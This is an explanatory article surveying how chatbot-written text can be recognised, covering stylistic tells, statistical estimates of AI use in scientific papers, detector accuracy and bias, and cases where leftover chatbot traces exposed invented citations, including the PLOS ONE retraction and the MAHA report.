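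The em dash has also spread in published work. Using a method fixed in advance, Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, checked the discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a preprint server for the health sciences. The share with at least one em dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT to 20.3% in 2025. There was essentially no rise in acknowledgements and data statements, which authors have little reason to polish, so a change in the server's software is an unlikely cause. Czuma had first tried PubMed but found no em dashes because its processing replaces them, so a database can remove this kind of trace unintentionally.

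The share stayed near 4% throughout 2023, then doubled in 2024. Czuma attributes the delay to people taking time to adopt the tools. Another possible reason, based on Goedecke's point about GPT-3.5, is that early ChatGPT used few em dashes.

### Drift from version to version

Developers have a reason to remove a writing habit once it becomes well known. Em dash use in OpenAI's models fell from 10.62 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra used them 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT. A reader who still treats the em dash as a sign of a chatbot would now be more likely to suspect a person's writing than a chatbot's.

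Some AI models now use the well-known signs of AI writing less often, but they have other recognisable habits. Druck found that Astra used the well-known signs 29% less often than people did, but told readers what something isn't 12 times as often. Claude made "less X, more Y" comparisons at 82 times the human rate, and Gemini used intensifiers at 13 times the human rate. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes a later test by Graphite that found the same pattern. The new model's overall choice of words was 19% closer to human writing than its predecessor's, but it still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people writing on the same topics. Some of these may still be too rare for anyone to notice.

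AI models often say what something isn't before saying what it is, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The classical name for this figure is epanorthosis. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) traces the habit to advertising copy and motivational posts in the training data, and then to raters who reward emphasis. It describes the second step as an inference, since it did not compare base and tuned models. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others.

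Grammar seems to change more slowly than punctuation, though the evidence is mixed. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that nearly all the newer open models it tested still overused participial clauses and nominalisations. But Reinhart told WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that some of the patterns in his study had shrunk or disappeared in later versions of ChatGPT. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), models from 2023 wrote shorter news sentences than the *New York Times*, at about 18 or 19 tokens against 22, while two models from 2025 wrote longer ones, averaging nearly 26. The later models came from a different company and had more tuning, so release date is only part of the reason.

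Different companies' models also write differently at any given time. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models imitate particular people's reviews, and the results still fell into six separate clusters. Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdańsk, compared texts on diabetes and found that ChatGPT preferred "glucose" where Gemini wrote "blood sugar", according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. A list of signs based on one company's chatbot may therefore miss another's entirely.

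### People who pick up the words

The last source of drift is change in how people speak. Hiromu Yakura, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, led a study of conversational podcasts and academic talks on YouTube. According to the Reuters Institute, the study found that "delve", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" became more common in speech after ChatGPT's release. Podcasts are useful evidence because people in conversation seldom read from a script. Juzek supervised a student project that reached similar results, but told the Reuters Institute that ordinary language change could also explain them. Almost all of the 21 words in his first study with Ward were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots may have sped up an existing trend.

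Evidence from writing is weaker, because chatbot words may be becoming more common on the web only because chatbots are writing more of the text. This problem affects a Pew Research Center study from August 2026, which Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026) cites from a newspaper report. It also affects *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which found that the complexity of writing on online platforms varied less after ChatGPT's launch.

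Some people instead try to avoid writing like a chatbot. Jenny Campbell, a Reddit user whom WHYY interviewed, gave up em dashes and began putting mistakes into her comments after strangers kept accusing her of being a chatbot. Raters may also be starting to dislike some chatbot words. In Juzek and Ward's second experiment, raters preferred abstracts rich in chatbot words 54.5% of the time when those words didn't include "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when they did. If the people who rate answers for AI companies have also come to dislike the word, the next models will use it less.

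## How much does a trace in a text prove?

A mark in a text is evidence of AI use only to the extent that it appears more often in AI text than in human text. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, the share of AI texts that contain the mark divided by the share of human texts that contain it. If "underscores the importance" appears in 12% of council reports written by chatbots and 3% of those written by people, its likelihood ratio is 4.

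The chance that the library report came from a chatbot also depends on the base rate, the share of all such reports that are AI-made. If one report in five is AI-made, the odds that any given report is AI-made are 1 to 4 before anyone reads it. Finding the phrase multiplies those odds by 4, which makes them even. Half of the reports containing the phrase would then be AI-made, and this share is the phrase's precision as a test.

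### A citation code and a stock phrase

Suppose an archive holds 100,000 reports. A stray code such as turn0search3 survives in 1% of the AI-made ones, because most officers notice and delete it. People also quote such a code in, say, 1 of every 80,000 human reports, so its likelihood ratio is 800. The table compares the code with the stock phrase at two base rates. All the inputs are invented.

| Reports that are AI-made | Mark | AI-made reports with the mark | Human reports with the mark | Precision |
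|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Citation code | 200 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 20% | Stock phrase | 2,400 | 2,400 | 50% |
| 2% | Citation code | 20 | 1.2 on average | about 94% |
| 2% | Stock phrase | 240 | 2,940 | about 8% |

A phrase that only 3% of human authors use is weak evidence at the lower base rate, where there are 49 human reports for every AI-made one. Human uses of the phrase far outnumber AI uses, so someone who accused every officer who used it would be wrong more than nine times in ten. The code is still good evidence at this rate because its false matches are much rarer than AI-made reports.

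The code also misses 99 AI-made reports out of every 100, so its absence is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text.

Several stock phrases together are better evidence than one, but not by as much as multiplying their likelihood ratios suggests. Three phrases with a ratio of 4 each would give 64 if they occurred independently, enough to move odds of 1 to 4 up to 16 to 1. They probably don't occur independently, because an officer who likes "pivotal" is more likely than most to like "underscores" too, so the second and third phrases add less than the first.

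### Innocent matches

False matches for the strongest marks come mostly from people writing about chatbots. Papers on chatbots in medicine quote "As an AI language model", and Wikipedia's guide contains nearly every code it describes. Glynn dealt with this by reading each hit in context, which is practical because strong marks are rare. A reader could check all 201 reports with the code in the archive example and throw out the one that quotes it. Reading the 4,800 reports with the stock phrase would help much less, because "underscores" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

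The likelihood ratio for an em dash depends heavily on which writers and chatbots are being compared. In Czuma's count, the share of medRxiv papers with an em dash in the discussion section had risen nearly fivefold by 2025. At the old rate, about one in five of the 2025 papers with an em dash would have had one anyway, and chatbots probably account for the rest. So an em dash in a 2025 medRxiv paper is fairly good evidence of chatbot use. It is weak evidence in an essay, since some essayists use more dashes than any model Freeburg tested. If the only chatbot in question is GPT-6 Astra, which uses fewer em dashes than people do, the likelihood ratio is below 1.

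### Estimates for a whole collection

A trace too weak to prove that one writer used AI can still help researchers measure AI use across thousands of papers, because they can estimate from older papers how often the trace appears without AI and subtract those cases. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which could show that many more people had died than usual without identifying which of them the virus had killed.

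Kobak's team recorded which words appeared in each of 15.1 million English abstracts in PubMed, and extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024. The share of 2024 abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, so chatbots had presumably processed at least 5.2% of them. The team then counted abstracts containing at least one word from a set. The share was 13.6 points higher than predicted for a set of 291 rarer words, and 13.4 points higher for a set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". The team took the average, 13.5%, as the minimum share of 2024 abstracts that chatbots had processed. The two sets have no words in common, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the choice of words produced the result.

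The minimum was about 5% for authors in the UK and Australia and 41% for computational papers from China. Kobak's team points out that native speakers may use chatbots just as much but be better at spotting and removing unnatural words.

Kobak and colleagues stress that their method cannot identify individual abstracts written with chatbots, but their figures allow a rough guess at how reliably a single word indicates a chatbot's influence. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many 2024 abstracts as predicted, so about one in every 28 abstracts with the word would have had it anyway. In the other 27, the word came from chatbots or from people who had picked it up from them. Finding the word in a biomedical abstract from 2024 was therefore strong evidence of direct or indirect chatbot influence.

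Words typical of ChatGPT became weaker evidence of its use once people heard about them. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, showed that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in arXiv abstracts from about April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly linked such words to ChatGPT, while "significant" kept becoming more common. They doubt that a new model caused the drop, because GPT-4o came out only in May. If they are right, authors were still using chatbots but editing out the notorious words. In that case, a growing share of the people who still write "delve" never knew it was suspicious, and some of them simply like the word.

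In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model reduce paragraphs from older, human-written papers to outlines and then expand the outlines back into prose. This showed how often each word occurs when a chatbot expresses the same content. For each month's papers, they then found the mixture of human and AI sentences that best fitted the words observed. If they had used only one word, and it occurred in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 4% of sentences in new papers, they would have estimated that a quarter of the new sentences were AI-modified, because 4 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 10.

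Across 1.12 million papers, the method estimated that 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts were AI-modified by September 2024, compared with 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in the Nature group of journals. But for November 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released, it also gave 2.4% for computer science and 2.5 to 3.4% for several other fields. A few percentage points of every estimate are therefore probably noise, which matters much more for mathematics than for computer science. The result also depends on how closely the sample rewrites resemble what scientists do with chatbots. Two studies of this kind estimated 35% and 18% for computer science abstracts from early 2024.

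Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched full papers from every field in Dimensions, a large research database. He counted articles containing at least two of eight words such as "pivotal", "crucial" and "noteworthy". He cautiously assumed that without chatbots the number of these articles would have grown each year at the fastest rate seen between 2017 and 2022. The 2024 count exceeded this estimate by about 731,000 articles, or 12% of the year's output. The same search with "red", "blue" and "yellow" found no surplus, so a change in the database's coverage doesn't explain the result. Gray adds that the method can't prove anything about one paper, because "sometimes, humans simply *do* write like that", and can't distinguish papers a chatbot wrote from papers it only polished.

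The newest estimate comes from *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), which found that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance by December 2025. Its figure for 2024 is 52%, more than four times Gray's.

Part of the difference arises because simple subtraction underestimates AI use. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while older trends predicted 33%. The gap is 17 points, but a third of the AI-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and so added nothing to it. The extra 17 points had to come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, and 17 out of 67 is 25%. The true share of AI-edited abstracts is at least that high, because some of them still lack the word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore used a list of words long enough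 that nearly every AI-edited paper contains at least one. In simulations where the true share was known, the method's estimates were within two percentage points of it.

The estimate is sensitive to changes in how people write because the word list is long. For comparisons between countries, the team used 251 words, and 83% of papers from 2022 already contained at least one of them. By 2025 the share was 95%, against about 84% expected without AI, which gives an estimate of 68% of papers with AI use that year. If people had picked up the words on their own and the expected share had risen to 90%, the same formula would give only 50%. The authors think such changes are small, and a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing help, supports that view. However, the estimate includes every paper in which a chatbot was used on any part of the text.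 In samples of equal length, 68% of discussion sections showed signs of AI in December 2025, but only 32% of methods sections.

The same list is nearly useless for judging a single paper. Since 84% of human papers would contain at least one of the words, the likelihood ratio can't be more than about 1.2. Finding one raises the chance of AI use in a 2025 paper from 68% to 72% at most.

### How well people judge single texts

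Most people are close to guessing when they try to tell AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which readers of short self-descriptions were right 50 to 52% of the time, and other research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people gave AI and human news texts almost the same scores. In a study reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), university lecturers did slightly better with German academic texts, recognising 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

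Experience with chatbots makes a large difference to how well people recognise AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four people who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and mistook about half of the human ones for AI, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They treated fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a human writer, although people make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots do. Five people who used chatbots heavily for writing looked for particular words and formulaic structures, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

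That vote is much better evidence than any one of the five opinions. One expert flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that tested Claude. Another caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the model had followed instructions to sound more human. Overall, individual experts flagged between 1% and 12% of the human articles. The vote flagged none, but there were only 150, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the experts because they resembled the first, who had done well, so ordinary chatbot users may not do as well.

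### How well detectors judge single texts

Detection software has improved quickly. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's general chatbot model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-made texts. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English, and Gemini flagged one. (One author works at Pangram.) GPT-4o, tested in the same way on a smaller sample, averaged only 55% at identifying who wrote the prose.

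The change matters because researchers often set detectors to flag 1% of human texts, which is too many when AI text is rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 texts are AI-made, a detector that catches 97% of them and flags 1% of the human ones will flag 970 AI texts and 990 human texts. At Gemini's rate, it would flag only about 10 human texts. The likelihood ratio is then over 9,000, though this figure is imprecise because it rests on a single error. A flag from one of the best detectors can now be stronger evidence than the citation code in the archive example.

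False flags were also rare in other tests. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from the control period. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno found that an earlier version of Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT.

A clean result from a detector is weaker evidence than a flag. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite human abstracts, and trained detectors only on a company's earlier models. These detectors usually worked on the next model, but caught just 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's. Using more detectors doesn't solve the problem, because it also flags more human writing. When the researchers ran 23 detectors together and counted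 a flag from any one of them, they caught nearly every rewrite, but also flagged one human abstract in eight. A teacher who tries one free detector after another until one flags an essay raises the risk of a false flag in the same way.

Answers are less clear for lightly edited text, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI prose. Some of the test collections in Desai's study count any text that has passed through a chatbot, even if the chatbot changed only 2% of the words, and leading models were right on only about 80% of such edited or rewritten texts. Some detectors label these texts "mixed", but that label is less safe to rely on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false flags on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as AI.

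### False accusations and second-language writers

The best-known evidence that detectors mistake human writing for AI output is a 2023 study by Liang and other researchers. They ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays were flagged by all seven.

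Many detectors of the time measured perplexity, which is how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. AI text is usually predictable, and so is the writing of someone with a limited vocabulary. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that false flags fell sharply when the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the students' word choices sound more native, even though AI had then edited the writing. The two groups differed in age and task as well as language, which weakens the comparison.

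Later results differ by detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company. Among the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the share falsely flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. After human editors corrected the same manuscripts, the share flagged rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for the well-known Fast-DetectGPT and fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE. The writers and their arguments hadn't changed, so those detectors were reacting to style.

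Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector, including a commercial one. Learners' Czech was less predictable to a language model than that of native schoolchildren, because grammar mistakes lower predictability more than a small vocabulary raises it. That result may not carry over to English, which has fewer word endings to get wrong. However, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites work in which carefully built detectors showed no bias against non-native writers of English.

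The 2023 finding still holds for some free detectors, but probably not for the leading commercial ones, at least on longer texts that no chatbot has touched. If second-language writers wrote even a tenth of the 9,687 human texts on which Pangram made no mistakes, its false-flag rate for them is very unlikely to exceed 0.3%, far below the 61% found in 2023. This is less certain for short texts. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, has reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers below 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper has only anecdotes of false accusations against autistic writers.

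Second-language writers face a newer problem that better detectors don't solve. They use chatbots more, often to fix their English. Holzwarth's team estimated AI use in 2025 at 72% for papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37% for the others. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite published abstracts to improve the prose, with instructions that went well beyond fixing grammar. Pangram then flagged 64 to 80% of the abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. These flags were correct in that AI had changed the wording, but they become false accusations when a teacher or editor reads them as proof that the author didn't do the work.

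Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. They suggest that long, academic words raise the scores. But Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when theologians also used long words, so undeclared AI use is the likelier explanation for most of the recent flags. After the researchers put AI rewrites through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text, the two detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. An honest author who asks AI for help with English can therefore be more likely to be flagged than a cheat who pays for a humaniser.

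Institutions already act on detector results. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its position papers with Pangram and rejected 178 without review, 18.4% of the submissions to that track. At a rate of one false flag in 5,000, the expected number of false flags among fewer than a thousand submissions is below one, so probably hardly any of the 178 were written without a chatbot's help. The score doesn't show how many authors wrote their own arguments and had a chatbot rework the prose. Karr's team recommends looking at drafts and revision histories and asking authors to explain their work. An officer accused over "underscores the importance" could likewise provide earlier versions of the library report.

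## What have leftover traces brought to light?

Anyone who finds turn0search3 in the library report knows that somebody used a chatbot, and so has a reason to check the visitor figures. Most of what leftover traces have exposed came from checks like this, in which somebody noticed a stray phrase, looked harder at the work around it, and found a more serious problem.

The best records come from academic publishing. Alex Glynn, a librarian at the University of Louisville, keeps Academ-AI, a public database of suspected cases, and his 2024 study covers the first 500.

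### Chatbot remarks in 500 papers

To find cases, Glynn searched Google Scholar, an index of academic writing, for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and "don't have access to real-time". He added papers from a list kept by Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research. He left out books, preprints, and anything dated before 2022 if a reputable index such as PubMed confirmed the date. That left 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. He then used software to sort the suspicious passages by type of wording, and one paper could count in several categories.

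| Wording in the paper | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|
| "I", "my" or "me", referring to the chatbot | 55.2% |
| Mention of a knowledge cutoff or last update | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here is" or "Certainly, here are" | 31.8% |
| Advice to look for newer or more authoritative sources | 20.6% |
| "You" or "your", addressed to the user | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| Self-description as a language model | 8.6% |
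| Warning that the chatbot lacks access to some data | 8.6% |

These shares partly reflect the search terms. Glynn looked for "certainly, here are", so the phrase was bound to be common in the collection, and he would have missed papers that contained only less familiar chatbot remarks. The study also describes ChatGPT's first two years, and OpenAI has since changed the "Regenerate response" button. Glynn later extended the analysis to 768 cases. His first version, from November 2024, predates the turn0search3 codes.

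Some of the papers raise doubts about their publishers as well as their authors. Thirty-four of the 500 contained chatbot remarks but carried publication dates from before 2022, when chatbots of this kind did not yet exist, so the dates are most likely false. Glynn had expected false dates, so he trusted an early date only when an independent index confirmed it. Another 62 articles came from journals that had no confirmed serial number or used one belonging to a different journal.

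But about a fifth of the papers came from major publishers, nearly all with explicit rules against undeclared AI text. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published 41 of the 51 conference papers. Glynn compared the journals in his collection with others in a directory of open-access journals and found that his charged authors a median fee of $1,982, against $842 for the others. In a separate database, his journals were also cited more often than their peers. He finds it paradoxical that journals with more money for editing make these mistakes. Size probably explains part of this. The journals in the citation comparison published a median of 363 papers in 2023, against 42 for the rest, so they had more chances to miss a remark.

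Journals acted on only 15 of the 500 papers (3.0%). They retracted six, formally corrected five and changed five without notice. One paper is counted twice because its journal changed it silently and later issued a formal correction. The formal notices took a median of 104 days. Only one of the five formal corrections made the paper comply with its journal's AI rules. The journal that published a review of a cholesterol treatment as a possible therapy for COVID-19 issued an erratum disclosing the use of AI tools but left "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023" in the article.

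More recent counts have concentrated on invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two such counts. Topaz and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers checked, and the problem grew from 2023 onwards. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao and colleagues, put the share of invented references in 2025 at 0.27% for PubMed Central (a large archive of biomedical papers), 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN (a preprint server used mainly by social scientists).

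The *Lancet* figure is about 0.003% of all the references examined, roughly an eightieth of the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. The *Lancet* study's inclusion of earlier years, when invented references were rarer, can't account for a gap this large. The methods evidently measure different things, since Topaz's team counted the fabrications it found, while Zhao's team estimated a total. The safer conclusion is that the number is rising, which both studies show.

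### A button label in a reference list

In March 2024, the open-access journal *PLOS ONE* published a study by six authors that compared traditional instruction with blended learning, a mix of online and classroom teaching. The study's reference list contained the words "regenerate response". According to Glynn, this led to a re-examination of the entire bibliography.

According to *Retraction* (2024), the editors could not verify 18 of the 76 references, and six more appeared to contain errors. The reviewers, copyeditors and typesetters had all missed these problems, which affected nearly a third of the list.

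The first and corresponding authors replied that they had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant, to improve the language. They sent replacement references, but several did not appear to support the sentences they were cited for. This is hard to explain as an ordinary error, since people who make one can usually supply the right source.

The editors had other concerns unrelated to AI. The article declared ethics approval from Soochow University in China but mentioned none from Pakistan, where the study took place. The authors then supplied approval documents dated January 2023. A checklist published with the article gave June 2022 as the start of recruitment, while the methods section gave January 2023. The first author said the later date was correct, but the journal could not get clarification from the institution. The editors also had doubts about who qualified as an author. They retracted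 the article on 18 April 2024. Two of the authors agreed, three disagreed, and the sixth did not reply or could not be reached.

Glynn points out that the label in itself did no more harm to the science than a misspelling would have. He also thinks that if the authors had copied the chatbot's answer slightly more carefully, the invented references might never have been discovered.

The *PLOS ONE* case shows that a leftover label can lead to the discovery of invented references, but not how often it does. The same label appeared in a paper on bladder treatment in the journal *Toxins*, where it revealed only an undeclared language edit. The researchers had used ChatGPT to edit the English of a newly added passage and, according to the published correction, forgot to remove the label "in their haste". Glynn's collection contains 58 papers with the label. Checking their reference lists, along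 with those of similar papers without the label, would show how often it accompanies invented sources.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025 a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published "Make America Healthy Again", a report on the health of American children. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of the report's citations were faulty. Four named papers that don't exist and three misdescribed real ones (Tuquero, 2025, *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*).

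On the same day, reporters at *The Washington Post* found the chatbot's citation code "oaicite" in some of the report's links. In their story, published in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, they also reported that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. Nearly half of the footnotes had links, and at least 21 of those links were dead.

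The order of events differs from the *PLOS ONE* case. Reporters already knew about the invented studies, and the code helped to explain where they had come from. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", and a health department spokesman referred to minor citation and formatting errors. Neither said whether anyone had used AI. Leavitt referred that question to the department, which did not answer Tuquero either, so the code was the closest the public got to an answer.

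Corrections to the report also make it hard to accept the official explanation that the problems were formatting errors. Tuquero compared the versions and found that the authors had changed some claims along with their sources. The first version put overprescribing at 25 to 40% of mild asthma cases and cited a paper that doesn't exist. The supposed first author, a children's lung specialist, told NOTUS that this overgeneralised his research. The new version dropped the figures and kept only "evidence of overprescription". A more general claim about advertising, backed by a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001, replaced the claim that advertisements for antidepressants led parents to make inappropriate requests.

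In another passage, the claim was roughly correct even though the reference was invented. The first version cited a non-existent paper for its estimates that 20 to 25% of adolescents had anxiety symptoms and 15 to 20% had depressive symptoms. The replacement source gave 21% and 17%. Readers therefore have to check a claim and its reference separately.

The code is stronger evidence of AI use than of falsehood. One "oaicite" marker was in a link to a story about baby formula on Wirecutter, *The New York Times*'s product review site. It showed how somebody had collected the source, but it was no reason to think the story didn't exist. Staff removed one marker from the online report that Thursday afternoon and the Wirecutter one that evening, but reporters had already seen them.

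### Courts, bot accounts and malware

Invented cases tend to be discovered quickly in court because the opposing side has a reason to look up every citation. Glynn cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers relied on rulings that did not exist. Courts have since punished other lawyers for the same thing. An invented ruling is a strong trace because the lawyer claims to have read it.

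Judges can leave traces too. In October 2025 an appeals court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge's ruling still contained a chatbot's remark offering a section re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste. A conviction has to rest on the judge's own reasoning, and the remark left it unclear how much of the reasoning was his, even if the defendant was guilty and the judge agreed with every word. Here, using the tool was itself a defect, which is rarely true of a journal article.

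Bot accounts on social media leave remarks because nobody reads their posts before they go out. When a model refuses a request, the software posts the refusal. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, of Indiana University, searched Twitter for "as an AI language model". Many of the hits came from people talking about chatbots, so the researchers had to separate these from accounts that seemed to be posting a model's output unread. They found a network of 1,140 fake accounts, many of them promoting cryptocurrency websites. One refusal was enough to draw attention to an account, and the links between accounts then exposed others.

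The evidence is weaker for malicious code. In 2024 security researchers at HP examined malicious scripts aimed at French speakers, in which comments in French explained the code almost line by line. Malware writers usually try to hide what their code does, so HP concluded that a chatbot had probably written it. This inference is sensible, but attackers can also copy code with comments like these from programming tutorials. Nor does the inference help much in finding out who sent the code or what it did, which a victim would want to know first. The investigators had to analyse the scripts as they would any others to answer those questions.

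### Clean text and unsupported claims

Stray formatting led Wiki Education to a much less visible problem. In the first half of 2025, its staff kept finding bold words and bulleted lists in odd places in articles by participants in its programmes. They didn't consider this serious in itself, since other Wikipedia editors can tidy a page if its facts are right. But the formatting made them wonder about the facts, so they manually checked the 178 articles that the Pangram detector flagged.

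*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real and relevant source for a plausible sentence, but the source did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

A search for non-existent references would have missed more than nine in ten of these articles, because the links led to real publications on the right subject. Readers had to look for the claim in the source to discover the fault, and the staff say that most of the edits they reverted had seemed acceptable on a quick look.

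Instructors found the same thing when they tried to verify work that students had often sworn was their own. The staff concluded that nobody should paste chatbot text into Wikipedia, because checking it takes longer than writing the article from sources.

The staff checked the flagged articles but published no matching figure for unflagged ones. Students also misread sources without a chatbot, so some human-written articles would fail the same test. It is hard to believe that nearly every cited sentence would fail in anywhere near two-thirds of them, but the size of the difference is unknown. The articles also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may follow their sources more closely.

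### arXiv's penalty

arXiv's rule of May 2026, under which authors who leave unchecked chatbot output in a paper lose access for a year, treats a single trace as grounds for a penalty. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the rule.

The announcement left out much of the procedure. arXiv uses a detection program to find suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses, according to CERN Courier. A section chair must confirm the evidence before the penalty applies, and authors can appeal, The Next Web reports. arXiv also applies the rule that later papers must first pass peer review less strictly than Dietterich suggested. Steinn Sigurðsson, the scientific director, told CERN Courier that a suspended author can ask for reinstatement after the year. arXiv then requires peer-reviewed papers "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension,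 and typically lifts that condition after three such papers.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, so one person's unread paragraph can cost the others a year. This gives every co-author a reason to read the final manuscript, which many would otherwise leave to whoever wrote it. There are two exceptions. People whose names somebody added without their knowledge are not responsible, and arXiv generally reports the person who added them to their institution. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main punishment to the collaboration itself, though it might still suspend the member who posted the paper. Sigurðsson says that both problems have already occurred, including papers that outsiders posted in a collaboration's name.

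The main criticism of the ban is that arXiv can't enforce it. In *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, expects authors to post thousands of manuscripts with invented references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals if arXiv pursued them all, but authors would have little reason to change if it pursued only a few. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supports the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, which produce papers for sale, and notes that legitimate authors can appeal.

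Richardson is right about the work involved, at least for references. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. Their criteria were deliberately strict, so some of the others may be invented too, but a moderator who wants incontrovertible evidence would need similarly strict criteria. At that rate, somebody has to look up about 15 references to find one that would justify a ban. The problem is also growing. At one of the field's main conferences, the count rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 a year later.

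Leftover remarks are much easier to judge than invented references. A moderator who reads that the data in a table are illustrative and need replacing with real numbers doesn't have to look anything up. But authors who know about the rule can remove such remarks in a minute, and it is much harder to enforce against invented references, which matter more. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past arXiv's moderators.

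Even a low detection rate might hurt paper mills. If arXiv catches one offending paper in 20, an author who submits one a year has a 5% chance of a ban that year, while an author who submits one a month has a 46% chance. This supports Abalkina's view of whom the rule affects, as long as a mill can't send in the next paper under a new name.

In October 2026 arXiv also capped submissions, which had doubled in two years, as Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media. Each author may now submit up to two new papers a month. The cap needs no evidence about how anyone wrote a paper, so it avoids the work of judging individual cases, but it applies to careful authors too. It has not yet reduced submissions. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, up from just over 30,000 in March, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

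### Do traces hold anyone to account?

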